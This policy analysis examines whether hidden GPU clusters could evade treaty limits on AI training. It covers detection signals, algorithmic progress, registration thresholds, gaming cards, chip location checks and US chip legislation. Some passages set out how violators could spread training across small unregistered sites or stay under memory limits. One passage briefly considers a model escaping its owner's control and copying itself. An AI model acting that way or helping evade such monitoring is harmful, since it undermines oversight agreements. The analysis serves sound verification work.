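| Total electricity and heat | Number of chips and their power ratings | Up to about four times as strong as with H100s |
| Heat and cooling equipment at one place | Chips per site | Stronger, unless the owner adds sites |
| Payments for chips | Number and price of chips | Often weaker, because the chips are cheaper |
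| Gaps in sales records | Number of tracked chips | Stronger for tracked accelerators, weak for gaming cards |
| Repairs and spare parts | Chips multiplied by running time | Up to about eight times as many failures with V100s |
| Buildings, power connections and deliveries | Number of sites | Stronger if every site has to stay small |
| Leaks by staff | Number of people and length of the project | Stronger if the chips need more sites and repairs |

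Internet traffic is a weak sign of a small node. Rahman estimates that nodes of up to sixteen H100-equivalents (16-bit) can take part in a run above 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic each. The average American connection can download at 310 megabits per second and upload at 57. Total traffic grows with the number of sites, but observers would have to link the sites before they could add up their traffic.

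### Nobody has measured the chance of detection

The power figures here are calculated from physics and product specifications, apart from the stated assumptions about overhead. Using them to estimate the chance of detection is much harder, because no published study measures how often observers would find an undeclared AI site of a given power.

Epoch AI's work comes closest to showing what outsiders can see. It has documented 96 data centers with a total IT capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* says it finds sites through news, satellite imagery and its own earlier research, then uses permits and company disclosures where these exist. The owner of a secret site would try to avoid news coverage and would publish no disclosures. The 96 sites are therefore weak evidence of how many hidden sites the same methods would miss, especially since most of them are far larger than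 the 2.5 MW needed for 10^25 FLOP on H100s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which builds on Epoch AI's project, recommends satellite images as one of several ways to check future agreements.

The other published numbers cover different things. Epoch AI assumes a 25% detection rate for smuggled chips, and the Plan A estimate includes the risk of holding chips back but not the later risk of running them.

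A blind test could supply some of the missing evidence. Governments or companies could choose a set of real data centers, give analysts only the information that treaty inspectors would have, and count how many AI sites the analysts found and how many ordinary buildings they mistook for AI sites. Wasil and colleagues call for related exercises in which one team looks for ways around an agreement's checks. Testing sites of 1, 10 and 50 MW would show how large a site must be before analysts can detect it, and so how large a training run must be before the extra power used by old chips helps inspectors.

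## Could such a cluster train a dangerous model?

A few hundred hidden H100s could not train a frontier model from scratch, but they could train an existing model further and then run thousands of sessions of it at once. How dangerous that would be depends partly on whether a hidden model has to be better than everyone else's to do serious harm, which is still unsettled.

Some analysts think a model's danger usually depends on how it compares with other models. On this relative view, a hidden project matters only if it can compete with declared ones, because a weaker model gives its owner little power over people with stronger ones. *Plan A* largely follows this reasoning. The MIRI draft takes the absolute view that any model past a certain level of ability is dangerous, whatever models other people have.

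### The relative view

The hidden project in the *Plan A* storyline has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that about half of the world's chips are used for AI research and development, so the declared projects have about 200 times as much computing power for research as the hidden one. They argue that the hidden project would advance slowly because compute drives much of AI progress.

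One reader doubted that the hidden project would progress so slowly. In the scenario, an unrestrained race would produce superintelligence by 2031, about a year after the pause begins, yet the hidden project seems to need until about 2044. The forecasters replied that the hidden project has far less compute. But if progress were strictly proportional to compute, the hidden project would need 200 years to match one year of research by the declared projects. The forecasters presumably assume that the hidden project gets many ideas from outside, or that the declared projects get diminishing returns from extra chips.

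The best argument for the relative view is that people can use declared AI for defence. With better models and far more chips, they could find and fix the software flaws that a hidden model might exploit. The hidden project's owner would also need factories, robots and more chips to turn a capable model into military power, and outsiders would probably notice those.

The point about factories comes from a commenter who wanted to go further than *Plan A* and dismantle the chip industry. The commenter thought a superior hidden model would be more dangerous under *Plan A*, because its owner could try to take over some of the huge declared clusters and existing robots.

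The defenders' advantage also lasts only while declared projects keep improving. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that 100,000 hidden GPUs, which would give little advantage under *Plan A*, might give a large one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. In their example, a decade of secret research makes training 10 to 100 times more efficient, and the project comes within a few years of fully automating AI research.

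### The absolute view

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help develop such a model, or if someone could modify it to do either. Barnett also helped write the MIRI draft, so his paper develops the draft's position and is not independent support for it.

Scher and colleagues want to stop training before anyone produces a dangerous model, mainly because training is much easier to control than use. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so an agreement to monitor large clusters can't contain a model once it exists. A developer also can't prove that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training produces many saved copies and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk.

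By this standard, the hidden project could be dangerous even with only 0.25% of the world's chips. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, more than three times the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that defenders would always win. They say some technologies favor the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would win in the long run, attackers may have AI that can break into critical systems before anyone has secured them. A declared model strong enough to defend against a dangerous hidden one might itself be dangerous, especially if its developers could not control it.

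Supporters of *Plan A* reply, with good reason, that a complete halt would stop the defenders from improving, which would make every hidden chip more valuable. They also expect a halt to break down eventually and restart the race.

Another weakness of the absolute view is that nobody knows where the dangerous level begins. Barnett acknowledges this and recommends acting early. He treats existing models as safe enough to keep running, but his definition of a dangerous model includes those that could substantially help with AI research, which companies are trying to build. If such a model already exists, limiting training is no longer enough.

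### How better algorithms stretch a fixed stock of chips

Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which reach the same ability with less compute. Hidden chips get no faster with age, but each operation they perform becomes more useful as methods improve:

value in today's FLOP = operations performed × (yearly improvement)^years

Published estimates of the yearly improvement range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, according to Barnett. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models' scores on many tests onto one scale, gives a main estimate of about 6. The highest estimates run from 16 to 60.

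Rahman assumes a factor of only 1.5 under an agreement like the MIRI draft. The drafters want to stop progress in AI methods completely, but he considers a partial slowdown more realistic. He chose the number after corresponding with them, and it is an untested input to his model.

The table applies each rate to a run of 10^25 FLOP three years from now. The last column shows how many H100s it would then take to match in 100 days what 10^25 FLOP achieves today, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Today it would take about 2,900 H100s.

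| Yearly improvement | Value of 10^25 FLOP after three years | H100s needed to match today's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 × 10^25 | 870 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 110 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 | 14 |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10^28 | 1 |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^30 | less than 1 |

If training algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, a future hidden run at the EU threshold would have more effective compute than a run at SB 53's threshold today. At 1.5 times a year, it would have about as much as the training run for Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024.

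The last two rows are not believable as three-year forecasts. A model still has to fit in memory, and a single H100 can't hold one that needs a terabyte. The highest rates also come from short periods, and there is no reason to expect them to continue under an agreement that restricts research.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Rahman describes the factor of 3 as progress in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Test scores also reflect improvements in later training and in data, so studies that use them should find faster progress.

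The rate at which compute requirements fall is also hard to measure. As a check on its main estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The estimated reductions range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it has so few examples. Short gaps between releases can also produce absurd results. If a model used a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, the method would imply a 5^12-fold, or 244-million-fold, improvement per year.

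Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of progress at the usual rate, and another jump of that size could come with little warning.

A training limit therefore becomes less effective over time. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about four years. At a factor of 1.5, this would take about eleven years. The number of chips that inspectors can safely ignore shrinks at the same rate. After three years at the faster rate, four RTX 4090s could do as much as sixteen H100s can today, provided the model still fitted in their memory. Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement that did not restrict research would last only a few years,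 unless its monitoring became draconian.

### Would a hidden project learn of new algorithms?

A hidden project gains from better algorithms only if it learns about them or discovers them itself. *Plan A* would make learning about them easy by requiring companies to publish their research. Its forecasters accept that hidden projects would read the results. They try to limit the damage by making most progress come from additional chips, which a hidden project can't get by reading research. They also expect companies to spend less on discoveries they can't keep to themselves.

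One commenter replied that being first with a discovery would still be valuable. According to another, one of the forecasters has since said on a podcast that regulation, not just transparency, has to be the main way to slow research.

Other critics would restrict publication, noting that the transformer and many other breakthroughs spread because researchers shared them freely. But secrecy would do little to stop the American and Chinese governments, the two most able to run a hidden project. Under the critics' own proposal, each country would place officials in the other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of each discovery and could pass it on to a secret team. Secrecy would be more useful against companies, smaller states and criminals, who would lack that access.

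How much a leak helps also depends on the discovery. A new model design can fit into a short paper, but large collections of practice problems and software tuned to particular chips are harder to pass on. Some methods work only with a lot of compute. One commenter claimed, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is even roughly right, a small cluster would gain much less than the published rates suggest.

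A project that learned nothing from outside would still make some progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an improvement of 10 to 100 times in a decade, or about 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. Rahman's 1.5 lies within that range, but both figures are assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence.

### Why the owner may not need to train from scratch

The cheapest way to get a capable model is to download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone can run it and train it further. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. Scher and colleagues gave a similar figure for the gap between countries in 2025, when they thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

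A violator who starts this way doesn't have to repeat the model's original training. Training V3, for example, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the MIRI draft's limit for new training. The draft's limit for further training, 10^23 FLOP, would be enough to train V3 on another 450 billion tokens, or 3% of its original amount. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would cover 4.5 trillion tokens, or 30%.

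That could make a model much better at a particular task, but it might not close a four-month gap in general capability. If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the frontier's effective compute grows about 2.5-fold in four months. To make up that difference for V3 through ordinary pre-training alone, the owner would need another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1,450 H100s for 100 days. The newest open models probably took more compute to train than V3, so closing the gap for them would also take more.

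Open-weight models would help a hidden project more under an agreement that halts AI progress than under one that lets declared models keep improving. *Plan A* would let them improve but ban new advanced open-weight models, so a downloaded model would fall further behind each year. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the plan would still work without that ban, which makes sense if only the gap behind declared models matters. Under the MIRI draft, declared models would also stop improving, so a hidden project could start from a downloaded model a few months behind them and then overtake them.

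Better methods could also make models that people have already downloaded more dangerous. One critic of *Plan A* warned that developers might publish a technique that makes existing open-weight models dangerous.

A major power whose companies have trained a frontier model may not need open models, because it can secretly keep a copy of theirs. Other countries could not verify that it had deleted every copy. A hidden cluster would then start from that model and spend all its compute on improving it.

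### What reinforcement learning and many copies demand

Developers improve finished models partly through reinforcement learning, which can use most of the chips' time to generate the model's attempts at problems. Reinforcement learning suits hidden hardware better than pre-training does, because separate groups of chips can work on different problems without constantly exchanging data. Rahman, following Kryś and colleagues, also considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to spread across sites than pre-training.

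The model still has to fit on each group of chips. A terabyte of parameters fills 13 H100s, so in practice the owner would use two eight-chip servers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The same model would fill 32 RTX 5090s or 42 RTX 4090s, and would run much more slowly on them because the links between those cards are slow.

Training the model takes more memory than running it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fit in a terabyte. Training all of them at 16 bytes each would take 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. LoRA avoids most of this by training only a small set of added parameters, though that may limit how much the model can learn.

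Spreading reinforcement learning across sites also takes communication, because the GPU groups that generate attempts periodically need the updated model. Sending a one-terabyte model takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. The owner would have to send compressed changes, use LoRA or accept that some groups work with an outdated model.

Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. V3 needs about 74 billion operations to produce one token, two for each parameter it uses. Suppose chips reach 10% of their 16-bit peak when generating text and each session produces 50 tokens per second. One H100 could then support about 27 sessions at once, assuming it belongs to a group large enough to hold the model.

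| Chips | Sessions at the same time |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 430 |
| 290 H100s | 7,800 |
| 500,000 H100s | 13 million |
| 200 million H100s | 5.4 billion |

The totals could easily be off by a factor of several, but the proportions would stay the same. The cluster that trains a model to 10^24 FLOP in 100 days can then run enough sessions to do the work of a large organisation, if each session can replace an employee. But the world's chips could run almost 700,000 times as many sessions, so the cluster can't compete with the rest of the world.

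Developers can also partly make up for a weaker model by using more compute to let it reason for longer or try a problem repeatedly. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of this extra compute, its owner may still need a large cluster.

### Which dangers need only one good model?

Some harms need very little hardware. A model might need only a few sessions to guide someone through making a biological weapon, and the laboratory work would take far longer than the computing. The owner could also publish the model, and thousands of other people could then run it on their own machines. The number of hidden chips is almost useless for judging these dangers, so the absolute view fits them best.

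The same is true of a model that could escape its owner's control and copy itself to other computers. Once it had escaped, it would no longer depend on the hidden cluster. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet to stop such a model, and he warns that even these might fail. This could happen even with a small hidden cluster, although the model would have to be very capable.

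Other harms depend on scale. A state that wanted to monitor a whole population, run a large part of its economy with AI or direct an army of drones would need millions of sessions. It would also compete with countries that used declared AI for similar work. The relative view is more convincing for these harms, because 500,000 chips can do only a small share of what 200 million can.

Cyberattacks fall in between. One session might find a serious flaw in widely used software, but attacking many targets would take more sessions. Defenders with better models might also find the same flaws first.

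The hardest case is automated AI research. Barnett says a model that could automate this research might bring rapid algorithmic progress merely by running, without another large training run. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat compute as a key driver of progress, which suggests that thousands of automated researchers would soon have more ideas than they had chips to test. A few hundred H100s could lead to a much more dangerous model if small experiments are enough, but even 500,000 might be too few to catch up if the important experiments have to be large. No public evidence settles which is true.

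### Who could afford it, and for what purpose?

Rahman estimates the cost of a complete cluster by multiplying the price of the chips by 1.64 for the servers and by another 1.23 for the rest of the cluster. At $25,000 per H100, that comes to about $50,000 per chip. The hardware for a 100-day run at one site would cost about $1.5 million for 10^23 FLOP, $15 million for 10^24, $150 million for 10^25 and $1.5 billion for 10^26. Smuggled chips would cost more, but a longer run would need fewer chips.

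There seem to be no published budgets for groups that might try this, so the second column below is a rough judgement.

| Actor | Hardware it could plausibly afford | Likely aim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Up to a few million dollars, enough for 10^23 FLOP | Fraud, extortion or, rarely, mass harm | Finding skilled staff |
| Company | $15 million to $150 million, enough for 10^24 to 10^25 | Profit | Using the model without revealing it |
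| Small state | $150 million to $1.5 billion, enough for 10^25 to 10^26 | Cyberattacks, surveillance, deterrence | Importing chips under foreign pressure |
| Major power | Tens of billions of dollars, enough for 10^27 | Advantage over its rivals | Hiding a project of that size |

A criminal group would have little reason to train a model from scratch, because an open-weight model with some further training would usually be good enough for fraud or extortion. A group that wanted to cause mass deaths would be far more worrying, since it might need only one capable model and would not care about keeping up with the frontier. Its members would still need to be able to act on the model's advice.

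Companies have the money and often the staff to train a model on a hidden cluster, but a company earns the most from AI by selling it, and customers would ask where an unusually good model came from. The company could use the model internally, for trading or software development, but the possible gains would have to outweigh the risk that an employee reports the cluster. Open-weight models and permitted uses of declared chips would meet many of the company's needs legally.

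A small state could benefit from a model without selling it. It could afford a 10^25 FLOP training run more easily than most companies, but would have to import nearly all its chips. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement led by the United States and China to pressure such states with sanctions and, as a last resort, by acting to disrupt the project. Barnett thinks a few uncooperative states might be manageable, unless they gathered enough untracked chips to make monitoring pointless.

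Only a major power could plausibly assemble 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $25 billion at Rahman's prices. It could also draw on its own companies' chips, models and researchers. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers an open US project at a single site using 7.4 gigawatts and estimates that the generating equipment might cost about $8 billion. Two sites already under development, at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania, could reach that power with about 2% and 6% of their states' generating capacity, respectively. Chips would therefore limit such a project before electricity did.

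A secret project could not requisition power plants without people noticing, so Epoch AI's example is an upper limit on what a major power could hide. A major power would also gain the most from a large fleet, because it would be trying to overtake rivals that have their own. The actors with the least money would gain most from a single capable model, and they could start with one that someone else had already trained.

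## Which rules on chips and clusters make hiding harder?

Rules on chips and clusters work best against companies and other private groups, and for chips that manufacturers have not yet sold. They do much less about chips already in use. They are also weaker against a government that breaks them within its own territory, because it controls the records and police there.

### Why the limit is sixteen H100s

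Under the basic rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners must register any cluster faster than sixteen H100s (in 16-bit arithmetic) and keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would need registration even if nobody had connected them. Smaller groups can stay where they are, but owners may not split a cluster to get under the limit or rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

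The limit of sixteen H100-equivalents is a compromise. Sixteen H100s running at half of their 8-bit peak would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so breaking the training limit with a single unregistered group would be slow. Few private individuals own that much hardware. A lower chip limit would leave violators less room, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. Scher and colleagues expect that finding sites with 10,000 chips would be relatively easy, are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. Even so, they say the chip limit might have to drop to eight H100-equivalents, which would still allow one standard eight-chip server per site.

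Customers who rent chips could also split a training run among several cloud accounts. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could detect this by pooling records they mostly keep already. Pooling records would not help detect training on chips that a violator owns.

### What a memory limit adds

Scher and colleagues limited speed because they thought it mattered more than a chip's other properties, such as memory. Low-communication training weakens that argument, because each node normally has to hold the whole model. Fifty A100s, whose combined speed is just under the limit, can hold a model about three times as large as sixteen H100s can.

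MIRI therefore amended the definition in April 2026. A cluster must now also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. The table shows how many chips of each type an owner could keep in one place without registering them.

| Chip | Speed limit only | Total memory of that group | With the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 |
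| GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 |
| B300 | 7 | 1,876 GB | 4 |
| A100 80GB | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 |
| V100 32GB | 126 | 4,032 GB | 40 |
| H20 | 106 | 10,176 GB | 13 |

The amendment cuts the largest unregistered group of A100s by two-thirds and the largest such group of H20s by almost nine-tenths. By Rahman's figures, the largest model an unregistered node can hold would shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

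It is less clear how much this would hurt a violator. MIRI claimed in its announcement that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training "frontier-scale" models, but did not give a size in FLOP. Rahman estimated in a later paper that the cost rises by about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both say the violator would need about five times as many nodes.

If five times as many nodes cost 50% more in total, each node costs about 30% as much as before. That fits a violator who replaces groups of 50 A100s with groups of 16, but not the network Rahman found cheapest for 10^25 FLOP, which had 34 nodes of GH200s. With 50% more money, its owner could buy about 57 nodes of 16 H100s, less than twice as many.

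The amendment would also not affect three of Rahman's cheapest networks, those for training runs of 10^24, 6.6 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Their nodes have sixteen H100s each, with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which does not exceed the limit. The amendment would affect only his networks for runs between about 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, whose nodes have more memory. It would not address the cheapest known way to break the draft's own training limit with small sites. Lowering both limits to the level of eight H100s would also affect the three networks with sixteen-H100 nodes, but would be harder to enforce.

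### Do gaming cards count?

Scher and colleagues draw no fixed line between AI chips and other chips. Any hardware that an owner could use for AI counts towards the speed limit, so a large enough group of gaming cards must be registered. The threshold depends on which of the RTX 4090's two 16-bit speeds inspectors use, and the draft does not specify one. An owner could keep 96 cards without registering them if inspectors use 165 trillion operations per second, the relevant speed for most training. The number falls to about 48 if they use 330 trillion, the basis for the card's score under American export rules.

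It is also unclear which kinds of memory count toward the memory limit. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips right beside the processor, while gaming cards use a cheaper kind called GDDR. MIRI's new definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which could include both, but in the same announcement MIRI describes the change as a limit on HBM. Rahman counts only HBM and says that render farms (banks of graphics cards that film studios use to compute images) would not need registration if they use GDDR. One sentence in his paper also gives the limit as 4,000 gigabytes, which contradicts the rest of the paper and is probably a mistake.

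The next table applies both readings to five owners, using the lower speed for the RTX 4090. The two studios are invented examples.

| Owner | Cards | Memory | Covered if only HBM counts? | Covered if all accelerator memory counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 8 RTX 4090s | 192 GB | No | No |
| Small studio | 40 RTX 4090s | 960 GB | No | No |
| Research group the size of Sun and colleagues' test | 64 RTX 4090s | 1,536 GB | No | Yes |
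| The Tsinghua team | 96 RTX 5090s | 3,072 GB | Yes, by speed | Yes |
| Large studio | 200 RTX 4090s | 4,800 GB | Yes, by speed | Yes |

Hobbyists would not have to register under either reading, while a large studio would exceed the speed limit and have to register even with Rahman's exemption. The dispute over memory matters mainly for owners of 54 to 96 RTX 4090s. If inspectors used the card's higher speed, these owners would have to register anyway.

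Registration could be a heavy burden for owners of small covered clusters, who might have to move their chips to a shared, monitored site and use them remotely. Cloud customers already use chips remotely, but it would be awkward for a studio with huge video files or a university that teaches on its machines. Because chips in one place count together, an internet café or a computer shop with a hundred high-end gaming PCs might also need to register.

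Exempting GDDR would spare some of these owners, but it would also help violators. A group of 96 RTX 4090s has as much memory as the sixteen GH200s that the amendment rules out. If all accelerator memory counted, a violator could keep only 53 of the cards at each site and would need roughly twice as many sites for the same run. Even then, the limit would constrain gaming cards less than it appears to, because neither reading counts a server's ordinary memory, which can hold most of the model.

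One compromise would be to count all accelerator memory but let owners register gaming cards without moving them. Inspectors would then know where the large groups of cards are, and most studios and universities would face only paperwork and an occasional visit.

### Should governments restrict sales of gaming cards?

Export rules could reduce the number of gaming cards that reach a violator. The main argument for tightening these rules is that buyers will switch to gaming cards if governments restrict only accelerators. IAPS estimated that high-end gaming cards offer three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar as accelerators. Nvidia has limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and manufacturers generally want companies to buy their more expensive data-center chips. But IAPS warns that manufacturers might make gaming cards more suitable for AI if those cards became the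 only way to sell to Chinese AI developers.

The arguments against such rules are stronger if an agreement sets a low training limit. A violator needs about 1,750 RTX 4090s for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so even a strict quota would probably let enough cards through. New export rules also would not cover cards that people already own, and they would affect a very large number of customers who only want to play games. Chip designers can adjust a card to fit almost any technical limit, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090D.

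There is little political support for it either. Brian Mast, a Republican whose House committee approved a chip export bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, said he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for video games (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). That distinction is easier to apply to a game console than to an RTX 5090, which can both run games and train models.

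Checks on bulk buyers look more useful than a ban. IAPS recommends that exporters investigate their customers and avoid distributors who might supply data centers, and that manufacturers end warranty and support for cards they suspect are being used in a data center in a country such as China. The draft treaty would have governments make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which is about six RTX 4090s.

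The draft also requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips. If gaming cards counted as AI chips, this rule could apply to a single card sold in a shop, so the drafters would have to define gaming cards carefully here too. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition to an annex.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Location checks use a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away.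 A reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

This method suits export controls, where the question is whether a chip has reached China. It would be less useful under a treaty that China had signed, because a chip there could be in a declared data center or in a hidden one in the same city, and ordinary network delays are too irregular to show which.

Under a treaty, inspectors might learn more from chips that stop responding. Rahman expects that a large number of unresponsive chips would alert the authorities to a violation, but a few hundred might not. At the 9% annual failure rate derived earlier from Meta's figures, which is probably too high, 90,000 of a million tracked chips would fail in a year. The about 290 H100s needed to exceed the draft's training limit in 100 days could easily go unnoticed among them. Inspectors would therefore have to see the failed chips, as the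 draft's rule on certified destruction requires.

The biggest gap is the chips that manufacturers have already sold. Rahman says current hardware lacks these mechanisms and that nobody can add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware, so the gap will last as long as those chips are useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a second processor to existing chips, but inspectors would have to find the chips first. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip security able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might be ready within months.

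Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working when their licence expires, unless an authority renews it. Hidden chips would then become useless even if nobody found them. A companion proposal would let chips exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. Rahman says this would block the communication DiLoCo needs, but that seems doubtful because DiLoCo's main advantage is that it works over slow connections.

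### What Congress had done by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no American law required location checks on chips, but Congress was close to passing one. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Trump administration had not endorsed the measure in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Some conservatives wanted it left out. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

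The Chip Security Act may not lead to location signals. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose location signals, but it could also settle for periodic audits. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists statements by the companies themselves as another option.

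Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly objects that an owner who expects an audit can move the chips back or hide the evidence beforehand. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that dummies fooled the company's own auditors, so inspectors should arrive unannounced and test the machines. Another part of the act would help detection more directly. It would require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

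The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Nvidia's staff privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they put nothing in writing.

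Nvidia has since partly confirmed his account. Eastland reports that the company will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. The requirement covers only one group of customers, and Eastland does not report how well the software would resist an owner who tried to deceive it.

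Even a strict version of the act would not cover most of the hidden chips. It applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad through a lawful channel, so it would not cover smuggled chips that stay in China. It would not cover chips inside the United States either, although an agreement would have to include them.

The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also protect these informants from dismissal and harassment, and require the authorities to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. No House vote on the bill had been reported by December 2026.

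These rewards would work better against smugglers than against a secret training project. An informant gets a share of a fine, but the United States would probably never collect one from a foreign government. Sixty days is also more than half of a 100-day training run. Rahman proposes a similar program that would cover unauthorised training as well as exports.

### Why governments are harder to stop

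Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against spread-out training and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are Rahman's own judgement and are not based on tests.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
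| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Unannounced inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Three of the six rules get a lower rating against states. A government could exempt its own project from a cap on internet speed or build private lines between the sites. It could also leave chips out of its registry, although foreign sales records and location checks would still give other countries some evidence. Whistleblowers inside a state project would risk prison or worse, and a foreign reward program might be unable to reach or protect them.

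The equal ratings for the memory limit and for inspections seem generous. A government that intends to break the agreement would not register a cluster just because its memory exceeded the limit. The limit would still help if foreign inspectors found one of the sites, since they could prove a violation without knowing what the chips were training. Inspections depend on access, and under the draft, China or the United States could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. If a private group ran the cluster, the local authorities could search the building.

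Rahman also recommends ordinary intelligence work, including checks on large purchases. He considers these purchases easy to detect when private buyers make them in a market economy. A state, however, can hide them in a military budget. He advises inspectors to visit all suspected sites at the same time, because training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing a node.
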